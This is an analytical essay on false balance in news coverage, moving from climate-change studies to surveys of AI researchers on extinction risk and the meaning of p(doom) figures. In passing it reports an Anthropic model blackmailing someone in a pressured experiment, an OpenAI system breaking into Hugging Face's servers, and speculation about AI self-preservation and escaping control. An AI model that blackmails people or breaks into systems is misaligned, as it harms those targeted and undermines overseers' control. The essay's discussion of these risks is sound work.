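Boykoff and Boykoff searched the New York Times, Washington Post, Los Angeles Times and Wall Street Journal for news stories about global warming from 1988 to 2002. They sampled roughly every sixth story, 636 in all, and found that 340 dealt with whether people were causing the warming. Of those 340, 53 per cent gave roughly equal attention to the human explanation and the view that natural fluctuations explained everything. Another 35 per cent presented both views but emphasised the human contribution. About 6 per cent emphasised doubts about the human contribution, and another 6 per cent left those doubts out.

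The researchers thought the 35 per cent came closest to the science, so a story could quote a sceptic and still be accurate by their standard. This answers the charge in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Journalistic Balancing Act?* that they were "essentially making a case for censorship". The study had named the institute as one of the industry lobby groups influencing American climate policy.

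In 1988 and 1989, most of the stories had emphasised the human contribution to global warming. Balanced accounts became the norm in 1990, as a small group of sceptics grew prominent and government officials replaced scientists as the most cited sources. W. Lance Bennett's theory that journalists follow the range of opinion among officials would predict this shift.

A weakness of the study is that it judged 15 years of coverage by much the same standard while the science was changing. Its benchmark was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said that scientists were unlikely to detect the enhanced greenhouse effect unequivocally for a decade or more. It did not find a "discernible" human influence on the climate until 1995. A balanced story from 1991 is therefore easier to defend than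 one from 2001.

The study also found that 78 per cent of 367 stories about what to do gave roughly equal attention to options ranging from voluntary to mandatory measures. Boykoff and Boykoff counted this as bias too, because scientists had called for immediate and mandatory action. *Boykoff revisited* (2008), a post on the blog Inkstain, accepts that false balance was a problem but objects that the paper confuses scientific findings with judgements about what ought to be done. The objection is a good one, because whether to force companies to cut emissions depends partly on who should bear the cost, and climate scientists have no special authority on that. An earlier post, *The Media and Climate Change* (2005), cites surveys in which Americans largely accepted that greenhouse gases were altering the climate, so it is unclear how far the balanced stories had misled them.

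False balance later became much rarer in print. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021) examined a random sample of 4,856 articles published from 2005 to 2019 in 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Maxwell Boykoff, who co-wrote the 2004 study, also worked on this one. Of the 2,662 articles that discussed the causes of climate change, about 90 per cent presented people as the main cause. Another 150 (5.6 per cent) were falsely balanced, and 113 (4.2 per cent) denied climate change or played down the human role in it.

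Differences in method explain part of the drop from 53 per cent to under 6. The later study left out the Los Angeles Times and the Wall Street Journal, and included letters and editorials. It also counted articles as accurate if they took the human cause for granted, such as one about a senator's plan for a bill to cut emissions. But the change is too big for method alone to explain. Both studies included the New York Times and the Washington Post, and in the later one only 6.9 per cent of relevant articles in the Times and 3.9 per cent in the Post were falsely balanced.

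Accuracy was lowest in 2010, at 82 per cent, soon after someone hacked and published climate scientists' emails, and highest in 2015, at 96 per cent. It also varied between newspapers, from 71 per cent at Canada's National Post to 97 per cent at the Toronto Star. At the National Post, 20 per cent of articles were in the denying group and only 9 per cent were falsely balanced, so ending false balance there would have left most of the inaccurate coverage in place.

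McAllister and colleagues conclude that it is time to stop saying that balanced coverage of the basic science still dominates. Other researchers had cited the 2004 paper more than 800 times since 2016, often as evidence of a current problem. McAllister told the podcast Planet: Critical that newspapers now get the science right but still give too much room to sceptics or people arguing for delay when they discuss solutions. That may be true, but it is harder to show, for the same reason the 78 per cent figure was weak.

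*Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared how often 386 prominent contrarians, meaning people who publicly oppose mainstream climate science, and the 386 most cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 articles published between 2000 and 2016. The contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49 per cent more than the scientists, who appeared in 17,530. In 30 mainstream outlets, the contrarians appeared in only 1 per cent more articles. The 224 most cited scientists appeared in 38 per cent more mainstream articles than the 224 contrarians who had published research.

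The 49 per cent figure sounds worse than it is. Many of the contrarians were already in the public eye, because Petersen and colleagues found them on lists of conference speakers and on a website that profiles climate deniers. Some were politicians or business people. The team chose the scientists by citations, but being highly cited doesn't make a researcher famous, as the Reuters Institute found with AI researchers. The count also includes articles that mentioned a contrarian only to dismiss him. In a closer reading of 2,256 articles from six outlets, only about 7 per cent featured people from both lists, though the share was 12 per cent at the Wall Street Journal. The contrarians' overall lead came mostly from blogs and smaller sites.

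### What readers concluded

Counting articles can't show whether balance misleads anyone. Koehler (2016) tested this in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* He told every participant exactly how many experts were on each side, to make the effect that critics of balance expected as hard as possible to find.

Koehler began with three similar studies of film reviews, in which almost 800 people recruited online estimated the overall critics' scores of ten unnamed films. Critics agreed that five of the films were good and were divided on the other five. Every participant saw how many reviews were positive, mixed or negative. Some also read an extract from the most positive review and one from the most negative, labelled as such. These people distinguished less sharply between the two groups of films. In the first study, their average estimates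 for the two groups differed by 34.3 points out of 100, against 35.4 for people who saw only the numbers. In the third study, participants had to rate each extract before moving on, so they couldn't skip it, and the gap was 30.5 points against 35.1. After adjusting for how each person used the scale, Koehler put the effects at 0.29 and 0.59 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small and medium.

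Koehler then gave 393 people one of four statements about economics, with the percentage of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. 93 per cent of the panel agreed that a carbon tax would cut emissions more cheaply than rules such as fuel economy standards, and 2 per cent disagreed. The panel split 38 to 36 on whether a higher minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs. Some participants also read a comment from one economist on each side. The comments made little difference when the panel was divided, but when it was nearly unanimous, people who read them thought the economists agreed less and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

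The effect was modest, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in perceived agreement that other factors in the analysis left unexplained. When Koehler asked how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement, the comments had no statistically significant effect, so the numbers may have helped most when the question asked for a number.

Koehler suggests several possible causes. One is that people are bad at allowing for how someone chose an example. In an older experiment, participants watched an interview with a cruel prison guard and generalised to other guards, even when the researchers had told them he was unusually cruel. Two opposing comments may also lead people to imagine the experts as two groups of equal size, or the conflict may make them feel unsure. His experiments didn't test which explanation was right. They also used topics that few people feel strongly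 about, and measured what participants thought the experts believed, not what the participants themselves believed.

Imundo (2021), working with the psychologist David Rapp, ran three experiments in which participants read contrarian claims, such as "climate change is not a problem", either alone or with arguments from climate scientists, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021). The claims lowered people's estimates of how far experts agreed, even when a scientist's view appeared alongside them, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. Since the claims had this effect on their own, the harm doesn't come only from giving both sides equal space.

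A dissenter's expertise seems to matter in some settings. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, participants believed a scientist's claim slightly less when the person disputing it had relevant expertise than when that person didn't. Their average belief ratings were 5.94 and 6.24, a difference of 0.14 standard deviations. Whether the dissenter had a vested interest made no significant difference.

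Readers can reason sensibly and still draw the wrong conclusion from a balanced story. Terzian imagines someone who inherits an unsigned painting and takes it to the only two specialists at a nearby university. One thinks it is by a famous artist and the other doesn't. With nothing else to go on, the owner can sensibly treat the question as open. Readers who know about a dispute only from two quoted experts are in the same position, so the reporter has to supply whatever else is known about the field.

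### Telling readers where the evidence lies

Dunwoody's remedy was weight-of-evidence reporting, in which reporters still present the conflicting views but also find out "where the bulk of evidence and expert thought lies" and tell readers. They don't have to decide who is right. In the Cambridgeshire case, a presenter could have opened by saying that nearly all climate scientists disagreed with Foster.

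Telling readers what most experts think helps, but it is uncertain how much. Imundo found that people who read a statement about the expert consensus after the contrarian claims did not perceive less agreement among experts, and sometimes perceived more. *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that weight-of-evidence reporting removed some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims create. In *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, telling people about the consensus protected them from a falsely balanced article, and so did warning them in advance how such articles mislead. But an earlier study cited there found that misinformation cancelled out the benefit of a consensus message. Koehler's participants knew exactly how opinion was divided, and the two comments still affected them. He cites another study in which figures about the consensus on vaccines worked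 better when shown with a photograph of the scientists who held the majority view.

Readers can also accept that experts agree without changing their own minds. Rode et al. (2021) report that consensus messages reliably raise people's estimates of agreement among climate scientists, but the effect on other attitudes, such as support for action, is less clear. A reporter whose job is to describe expert opinion accurately has still succeeded if readers learn how much experts agree, though a campaigner would be disappointed.

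The BBC adopted a version of the remedy. In 2011 its governing body, the BBC Trust, published a review of its science coverage by the geneticist Steve Jones. He generally praised the coverage but thought that rigid ideas of impartiality had given "undue attention to marginal opinion". The BBC then held workshops for its journalists, where, according to PsyPost, trainers said that including a wide range of views could itself create a false balance. In 2014 the Trust asked journalists to find out where scientists agreed and make that clear to audiences. In *The Distorting Reality of 'False Balance' in the Media*, vanden Heuvel welcomed this as an unusual case of a big media organisation acting on the problem.

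Radio Cambridgeshire planned its debate four years later. That September the BBC's director of news, Fran Unsworth, told staff in new guidance that impartiality didn't require them to include outright deniers of climate change, just as they wouldn't interview someone who denied the result of a football match. Sceptics could still take part in debates about how fast the climate would change or what governments should do. The 2004 study had blurred this distinction. The argument inside the BBC continued, and in 2022 its director of editorial policy, David Jordan, said that everyone should expect the broadcaster to represent their views "appropriately", even people who believe the Earth is flat. That could mean giving flat-earthers almost no airtime, but his remark is little help to a producer who is unsure what to do.

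### Why the charge stuck

Weight-of-evidence reporting depends on reporters being able to find out which position the evidence supports, and with climate change they could. The dispute was well defined: either people were warming the planet or natural causes explained all the warming. Petersen and colleagues found nearly 200,000 papers on climate change in one database. The IPCC had regularly reviewed the research since 1990, so a reporter on deadline could consult its latest report instead of judging the papers. Researchers eventually measured the consensus too, by surveying climate scientists and reading their published work.

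Without these conditions, a critic can complain that a story quoted a foolish person but can't easily show that its proportions were wrong. Boykoff and Boykoff relied on the IPCC rather than the 97 per cent figure, which came from studies published after the period they examined. An assessment body's clear conclusion on the disputed claim can therefore support the charge before anyone has counted the experts. Anyone who accuses reporters of false balance about AI needs something similar. Even in climate coverage, the charge was strong on the cause of warming but much weaker on what governments should do about it, because no survey or assessment of the science could settle how much people ought to pay to prevent it.

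## Is it false balance to pair a warning about AI with a dismissal?

When a scientist denies that people are warming the planet, a reporter can show how few colleagues agree. That is harder to do for either side of an argument about AI and extinction, because AI researchers' opinions vary so much. Whether quoting one warner and one sceptic misleads readers depends on the exact claim they disagree about.

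### The 2023 survey

Early in 2024, news outlets ran headlines saying that researchers saw a 5 per cent chance of AI wiping out humanity. The figure came from a survey that Katja Grace's group, AI Impacts, had run the previous October. The 2,778 researchers who replied had all recently published at one of five leading AI conferences or in one journal (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*).

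Grace's team worded the question about extinction in three ways. In the broadest version, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. When the team added "within the next 100 years", the median stayed at 5 per cent and the mean fell to 14.4. When they asked about the same outcomes resulting from humans being unable to control advanced AI, the median was 10 per cent and the mean 19.4. Depending on the version, 41 to 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more.

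A separate question concerned the long-run effects of machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. Thirty-eight per cent of respondents put the chance of outcomes as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, and the median estimate was again 5 per cent.

The answers to the three versions are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be likelier than all the ways combined, yet the people asked about it gave higher figures. Perhaps naming a route to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events.

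About 15 per cent of the people invited took part. The invitation was vague about the subject, so people already worried about extinction had no special reason to reply.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports several researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part because he thought many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the survey didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, complained that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace replied that at least one survey should establish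 whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern.

The assumption that Dietterich disliked can't explain the result. It was part of the question about long-run effects, but the three extinction questions didn't include it, and their answers were at least as high. Van Erven has a better point, since two people who both answer 5 per cent may be imagining different disasters. The survey is good evidence that a large minority of AI researchers took the danger seriously in 2023, but poor evidence that the risk was about 5 per cent.

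### Surveys since then

Later surveys have asked such different questions that their results don't form a trend. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey run at University College London in the summer of 2024, which asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4 per cent mentioned existential risk, 10.6 per cent malicious use and 7.1 per cent jobs. The team calls this a corrective to the emphasis on long-term, speculative risks.

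But the question asks for people's biggest worry, not how likely they think extinction is. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent may still worry most about jobs. The 3 per cent figure for existential risk also depends on how the team sorted the answers, since "alignment and control" (4 per cent), "advanced AI" (2 per cent) and "disempowerment" (1 per cent) were separate categories. Together, the four categories make up as much as 10.4 per cent, about the same as malicious use. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 per cent figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling future AI.

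Each team had links to a different side of the debate. Jack Stilgoe, who co-wrote the London study, has argued that existential warnings may act as a smokescreen, while AI Impacts received some of its money from funders worried about AI risk. Both teams published all their questions, so a reporter can check what respondents were asked.

Most experts expect AI to do more good than harm. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, McClain, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,013 American experts for the Pew Research Center between August and October 2024. Of these, 56 per cent thought AI would have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, and only 15 per cent were more concerned than excited about its growing use in daily life. The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly questions a panel that includes AI scientists, economists and people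 from industry, reported almost the same figure for a positive effect in spring 2026, 57.5 per cent, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

In May and June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel how likely AI was to kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population within a five-year period. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2 per cent if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and at 10 per cent if it is rapid, meaning that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. These experts presumably think extinction is less likely still, because it would require killing everyone.

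Another survey's results sound more alarming. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. For 18 of them, including false information and competition between developers, the experts saw at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe, so a headline about the result would need to include that threshold.

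*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of the warnings from the heads of AI companies. The experts may be too cautious, though, so this doesn't show that the executives were wrong. When the institute began its survey in April 2026, the best AI models had an 80 per cent success rate on software tasks that take a human expert 1.5 hours. The median expert expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

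All these surveys took place before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026, so they can't show how the incident, or the warnings that followed in September, affected expert opinion.

### How the threshold changes the answer

Suppose a story quotes one researcher who puts the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 per cent or more, and another who puts it lower. Between 38 and 51 per cent of those surveyed in 2023 agreed with the first, so the pair represents the field about as well as two people can. The same pairing can mislead if the threshold is different. The table uses the 2023 question about long-run effects.

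| Claim: the chance of an extinction-level outcome is at least… | Share of researchers who agreed | Effect of quoting one person on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 58 per cent or more | Overstates those who disagree, perhaps by a lot |
| 5 per cent | 58 per cent | Slightly overstates those who disagree |
| 10 per cent | 38 per cent | Slightly overstates those who agree |
| 25 per cent | About 10 per cent | Overstates those who agree about five times |
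| 50 per cent | About 10 per cent or fewer | Overstates those who agree at least five times |

The first row is a minimum, because everyone who answered at least 5 per cent also puts the chance at 1 per cent or more. The last row is a maximum, because anyone who puts the chance at 50 per cent or more also puts it above 25. The true share for 1 per cent or more may be closer to three-quarters. On the broadest extinction question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points, which would fit if a quarter of people answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter answered 20 per cent or more. In that case, quoting one person on each side would raise the share who put the chance below 1 per cent from roughly a quarter of respondents to half of those quoted.

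Whether sources disagree about AI risk can depend on the claim they are asked about. In an experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant subjects, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, put it at 0.12 per cent. The groups disagree about whether the risk is at least 10 per cent, but both put it above one in a thousand and below 50 per cent, so a reporter who asked only whether AI will probably destroy humanity would find no disagreement.

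Counting how many researchers hold a view can show whether it is rare, which is what the charge of false balance is usually about. The count can't settle who is right about extinction because, as Grace and colleagues point out, the researchers are experts in AI and not in forecasting.

### The dispute over *The AI Doc*

In a Techdirt review, Nirit Weiss-Blatt accuses the March 2026 documentary *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* of false balance. In the film, co-director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, interviews well-known people in AI to find out how worried he should be.

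Weiss-Blatt says the film opens with the direst predictions, rarely challenges them, and makes the people behind them look more moderate than they are. She thinks viewers should know that Eliezer Yudkowsky has called for airstrikes on rogue data centres and that Connor Leahy has proposed halting AI development for 20 years. She also quotes a newsletter writer who argues that predicting human extinction by software requires extraordinary evidence, which the people predicting it don't have. If that is right, a film can mislead viewers just by treating these people as one respectable side of a debate.

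Weiss-Blatt's charge depends on the evidence overwhelmingly favouring the other side, but she cites no survey of researchers or scientific assessment to show this. Surveys don't support her charge when it is applied to the claim that extinction is a serious possibility. They support it much better for Yudkowsky's claim that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, because few researchers gave a probability anywhere near that high. His prominence in the film could therefore mislead viewers about what most worried researchers think.

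She also says that the film gives too much authority to people who warn about AI and ends by recruiting viewers for a campaign by Tristan Harris, one of the people interviewed. That would make the film one-sided, which is a different fault from false balance. By her own account, it also has more than two sides, since it includes critics of AI's present harms, such as Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, as well as technology enthusiasts and the heads of three AI companies.

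Weiss-Blatt's strongest complaint is about factual errors. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, tells Roher that an Anthropic model learned to blackmail someone "on its own". Weiss-Blatt replies that Anthropic's researchers put heavy pressure on the model and tried hundreds of prompts before it did so. She also disputes a warning about drinking water and data centres from the journalist Karen Hao, whom she counts among the voices on AI ethics, so the lack of checking wasn't limited to claims by people predicting extinction. An editor should correct a false statement about an experiment even if many experts share the speaker's general view.

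### The charge from the other side

People who worry about AI can make the same charge against stories that let someone dismiss a warning without giving a reason. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compares scepticism about AI safety to the scepticism about climate science that delayed action on global warming. Field, who was on an AI safety fellowship, surveyed 111 people who worked in AI or had studied it, and found that 63 per cent knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with different aims will tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew least about such ideas were the least worried.

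If many sceptics don't know the arguments they are rejecting, a reporter who gives them equal space may be pairing an argument with a reaction. Yann LeCun's "face palming" tweet, for example, describes how researchers feel about the warnings but gives readers no reason to think the warnings are wrong.

However, someone can be right without knowing the jargon. Most astronomers know little about astrology, and they are right to dismiss it. People may also read about AI safety because they are already worried, rather than become worried by reading about it. Field's sample is small, about 10 per cent of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers in it came from the same fellowship as Field.

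Sceptics often have arguments, such as LeCun's reasons for thinking that nothing superhuman can appear suddenly, and people who warn about AI don't always offer them. Jacob Coxon's statement that people who build AI privately fear it will kill everyone is testimony about what they fear, and doesn't explain how the deaths would happen. If only one of two quotations gives a reason, a reporter can ask the speaker who gave none for one before deciding how much space each deserves.

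Both charges rest on a view about who has to prove their case. Weiss-Blatt thinks that people who predict extinction need extraordinary evidence. Someone who warns about AI might reply that when everyone's life is at stake, anyone who says the risk can be ignored needs very good evidence too. Equal treatment can therefore seem unfair to both sides. Surveys can't settle who has to prove their case, because that depends partly on how much people should give up to avoid a disaster that may never happen.

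### What a two-person story leaves out

A story that quotes one warner and one sceptic may leave out the many people in between. In 2023, 68 per cent of the researchers surveyed thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48 per cent still gave at least a 5 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. So about a third of all respondents were both optimistic and worried. They might sound like enthusiasts or warners depending on whether a journalist asked only about benefits or only about extinction.

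Other surveys found the same mixture. In Field's sample, 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are "generally overstated". Those percentages add up to 120, so at least 20 per cent agreed with both. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, in which the largest group, 41 per cent, saw both high risks and high benefits, compared with 21 per cent of the public.

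Critics of AI's present harms also fit badly into a story that pairs a warning with a dismissal, because a reporter looking for a sceptic may cast them in that role. In 2023, 86 per cent of the researchers asked about false information thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern. With a share that high, most of those who gave extinction at least a 10 per cent chance must also have been worried about false information. Someone who talks about deepfakes when asked about extinction is saying which problem they would put first, so the reporter still has to ask how likely they think extinction is.

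The odds can also hide a disagreement about how a disaster would happen or what would prevent it. Field found two clusters of opinion. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool, while others expected advanced systems to become agents that people couldn't control. About half of respondents thought advanced AI would develop a drive for self-preservation, and 35 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. The panel's estimates also depended heavily on how fast AI would advance.

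Reporters can investigate these disagreements more easily than a bare probability estimate. For example, they could ask both someone who warns about AI and a sceptic how a company would turn off an AI system that had copied itself to other people's servers. A computer security specialist could then say whose answer was more realistic.

### Could an expert panel settle it?

Critics of climate coverage could judge a story against the IPCC's findings. The closest equivalents to the IPCC for AI are the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' International Scientific Panel on AI.

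The International AI Safety Report can't show that it is false balance to quote both someone who warns about the odds of extinction and someone who doubts them, because it treats the likelihood of the risk as "unusually ambiguous". In this respect it is more like the IPCC's first report, published in 1990, than the IPCC's later ones.

It is more useful for narrower claims, such as its finding that current systems show early signs of capabilities relevant to a loss of control, but not enough to enable one. A source who says there are no such signs contradicts that finding, as does one who says the systems it examined could already escape human control for good. Giving either source equal standing with someone who describes the findings accurately could be false balance, unless the source has newer evidence.

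The UN created its AI panel in 2025 to advance scientific understanding of AI and inform UN deliberations, and chose the members in February 2026. That September, at an event in New York, AFP asked several members about recent warnings, particularly Coxon's. AFP's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) quotes Joelle Barral, an executive at Google DeepMind, as saying that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, complained that people had long talked as if AI risk were either existential or unimportant. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, said that if one person shouts very loudly, so can someone else.

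In AFP's account, none of the three UN experts said that the danger was remote, and one of them, Bengio, is among the best-known people warning about it. They objected to how people were talking about the risk, which a hurried reporter could present as a dismissal of Coxon's warning. They were also answering a journalist's question, not announcing a finding of the panel. A story should mention that Barral works for a frontier AI company.

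Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so when a story cites the report, the UN panel and Bengio himself, its sources are less independent of one another than they seem. Both bodies have many other members whom a reporter could call instead.

At the same event, Bengio distinguished between what scientists know about AI risks and what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, where experts still disagree. A reporter could apply this distinction to the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI has disclosed that its system broke into Hugging Face's servers, so a story doesn't need a sceptic to question that. But the claim that a more capable system could permanently escape human control is an extrapolation, so it would help readers to hear from a second expert who disagrees and can explain why.

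## What does a p(doom) figure tell a reader?

Interviewers often ask people who talk about AI risk for their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing a catastrophe. Many people use "doom" to mean human extinction, but some mean something broader, and few say how many years their figure covers. Readers therefore can't tell from the figures alone whether two sources agree.

### From forum comment to front page

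The term "p(doom)" seems to date from May 2009, when the programmer Tim Tyler used it in a comment on LessWrong. Tyler, a sceptic, wondered why people had so consistently overestimated p(doom), and suggested that "Doom sells". He later added that groups raising money to save the world have a reason to give a high figure.

P(doom) remained jargon until ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. In December 2023 a New York Times headline called it a "Grim New A.I. Metric". *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) reports that asking people for their p(doom) became almost common inside Silicon Valley and even outside it. Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, has put hers at about 15 per cent.

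In September 2026, the day after Evan Hubinger's post, Axios reported that millions of people had just discovered that leading AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of human extinction. As questions about p(doom) increased, Axios also published an explainer, *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026). According to Manx Radio, the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a treaty, which he sent the day after the post.

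Axios thought the panic came partly from a difference in language. People in AI laboratories can use 10 per cent as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, but outsiders hear a safety warning, as if Boeing's head of safety had told passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

### The same number for different events

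On stage in Washington in September 2025, Jim VandeHei of Axios asked Dario Amodei for his p(doom). "I really hate that term," Amodei replied, then said there was a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly". Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025) explained p(doom) as the chance that AI destroys humanity. Windows Central reproduced a post in which the question was about AI ending "in disaster", and TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* reported the answer as the chance of a "society-ending disaster". Amodei's own words could also describe a permanent dictatorship that leaves nearly everyone alive.

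Two years earlier, Fortune (2023) asked Amodei whether he was an optimist or a pessimist, and he put the risk that "this will go wrong" at "maybe 10% or 20%". He may have become more worried since then, or he may have had a different event in mind. Geoffrey Hinton was more specific on BBC radio in December 2024. According to NDTV, he put the chance of human extinction within 30 years at 10 to 20 per cent.

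| Who | Figure | When | Event | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | "10% to 20%" | December 2024 | Human extinction | 30 years |
| Evan Hubinger | ">10%" | September 2026 | AI killing all humans | "within the next decade" |
| Dario Amodei | 25 per cent | September 2025 | Things going "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk | About 10 or 20 per cent | March 2024 | AI ending humanity | None given |
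| Yoshua Bengio | "around, like, 20 per cent" | July 2023 | AI turning out "catastrophic" | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Britain's AI Safety Institute | 50 per cent | October 2026 | Doom, if someone builds superintelligence | None given |
| Yann LeCun | Below 0.01 per cent | April 2024 | AI wiping out humanity | None given |

Only Hinton and Hubinger gave both an event and a deadline. LeCun, whose figure is as vague as the others, also said that an asteroid was more likely to wipe us out. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an asteroid or comet causing an existential catastrophe this century at about one in a million. That is a hundred times lower than the 0.01 per cent in LeCun's figure, so it's unclear how small LeCun thinks the risk is.

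*Disambiguating Doom* distinguishes between the deaths of billions of people, the death of everyone, and the loss of most of humanity's future potential, which could happen without anyone dying. A reader's comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* (King, 2024) gives an imagined example of the confusion that arises when people mean different things by "doom". Alice says her p(doom) is 90 per cent, meaning that people will probably lose power to AI. Bob, who means extinction, says 5 per cent. They sound far apart, but Bob also thinks people will probably lose power, and Alice isn't especially worried about extinction.

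Paul Christiano tried to prevent this kind of misunderstanding in April 2023 by publishing separate estimates. He put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at roughly 50 per cent, but the chance of an AI takeover at only about 20 per cent. The following week the Independent ran a headline about a "50% chance AI ends in 'doom'".

### The same number over different periods

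Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone in each decade. The chance of surviving one decade is 90 per cent, and the chance of surviving three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent. The risk over 30 years is therefore about 27 per cent. In general, if the risk in each period is p, the risk over n periods is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If two people both say "10 per cent", but one is thinking of the next decade and the other of the next 30 years, their estimates of the risk per decade differ nearly threefold. Hinton's 2024 estimate works out at between 3.5 and 7 per cent per decade. On this basis, Hubinger's "more than 10 per cent" is above Hinton's whole range, although it looks like the bottom of that range when the time periods are left out.

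The calculation assumes a constant risk, an assumption that many people who warn about AI would reject. If they expect the danger to peak when someone first builds superintelligence, most of their 30-year risk might fall within a few years. A reporter can't convert their figures without asking how they think the risk will change over time.

Hinton's estimate of the risk may have risen even though his number has not changed much. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him telling the BBC in September 2026 that 10 per cent was "not unreasonable", though "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". The Chinese news site ifeng reported that he was responding to the claim about the next ten years, and that he now thought the disaster could come within a decade, having once expected it to take 30 to 50 years. If he meant 10 per cent within ten years, that is nearly three times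 the risk per decade that the bottom of his 2024 range implies. The ifeng article also attributed Hubinger's estimate to Jacob Coxon.

Coxon had written that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", which is easy to confuse with Hubinger's "within the next decade". The headline of Holyrood's *Researchers warn AI ‘could kill us all’* (2026) used Coxon's deadline, but the article began with Hubinger's. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), which warns against trusting such numbers, quoted Hubinger's post correctly but then described it as a greater than 10 per cent chance "by 2030". At a constant rate, 10 per cent over ten years would be only about 4 per cent by the end of 2030, so the error more than doubled the implied probability by that date.

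### A degree of belief

A p(doom) can only express how strongly someone believes that disaster will happen. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from records of many fires, but no one has records of other civilisations that built superintelligence. *What is "p(doom)"?* compares a p(doom) to giving a team a 20 per cent chance of winning against opponents it has never played. Someone who believes that should be willing to risk £4 to win £1 by betting against the team. The comparison is helpful but makes p(doom) seem slightly better grounded than it is, because a sports fan can learn from thousands of other matches, and nobody could collect on a bet that everyone will die.

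Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that a percentage from the head of alignment science at Anthropic sounds like an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such an event. Gold is right about the record, but someone who has thought through how a disaster might happen, and what might prevent it, may still have a better-founded belief than someone who hasn't. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether the person quoted has done that thinking.

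Waiting does little to show which p(doom) figure is right. Suppose a reader thinks two estimates of the risk of human extinction over the next decade, 10 per cent and 0.01 per cent, are equally plausible. If humanity survives the decade, the reader should favour the lower estimate by only about 53 to 47, because survival was very likely on either one.

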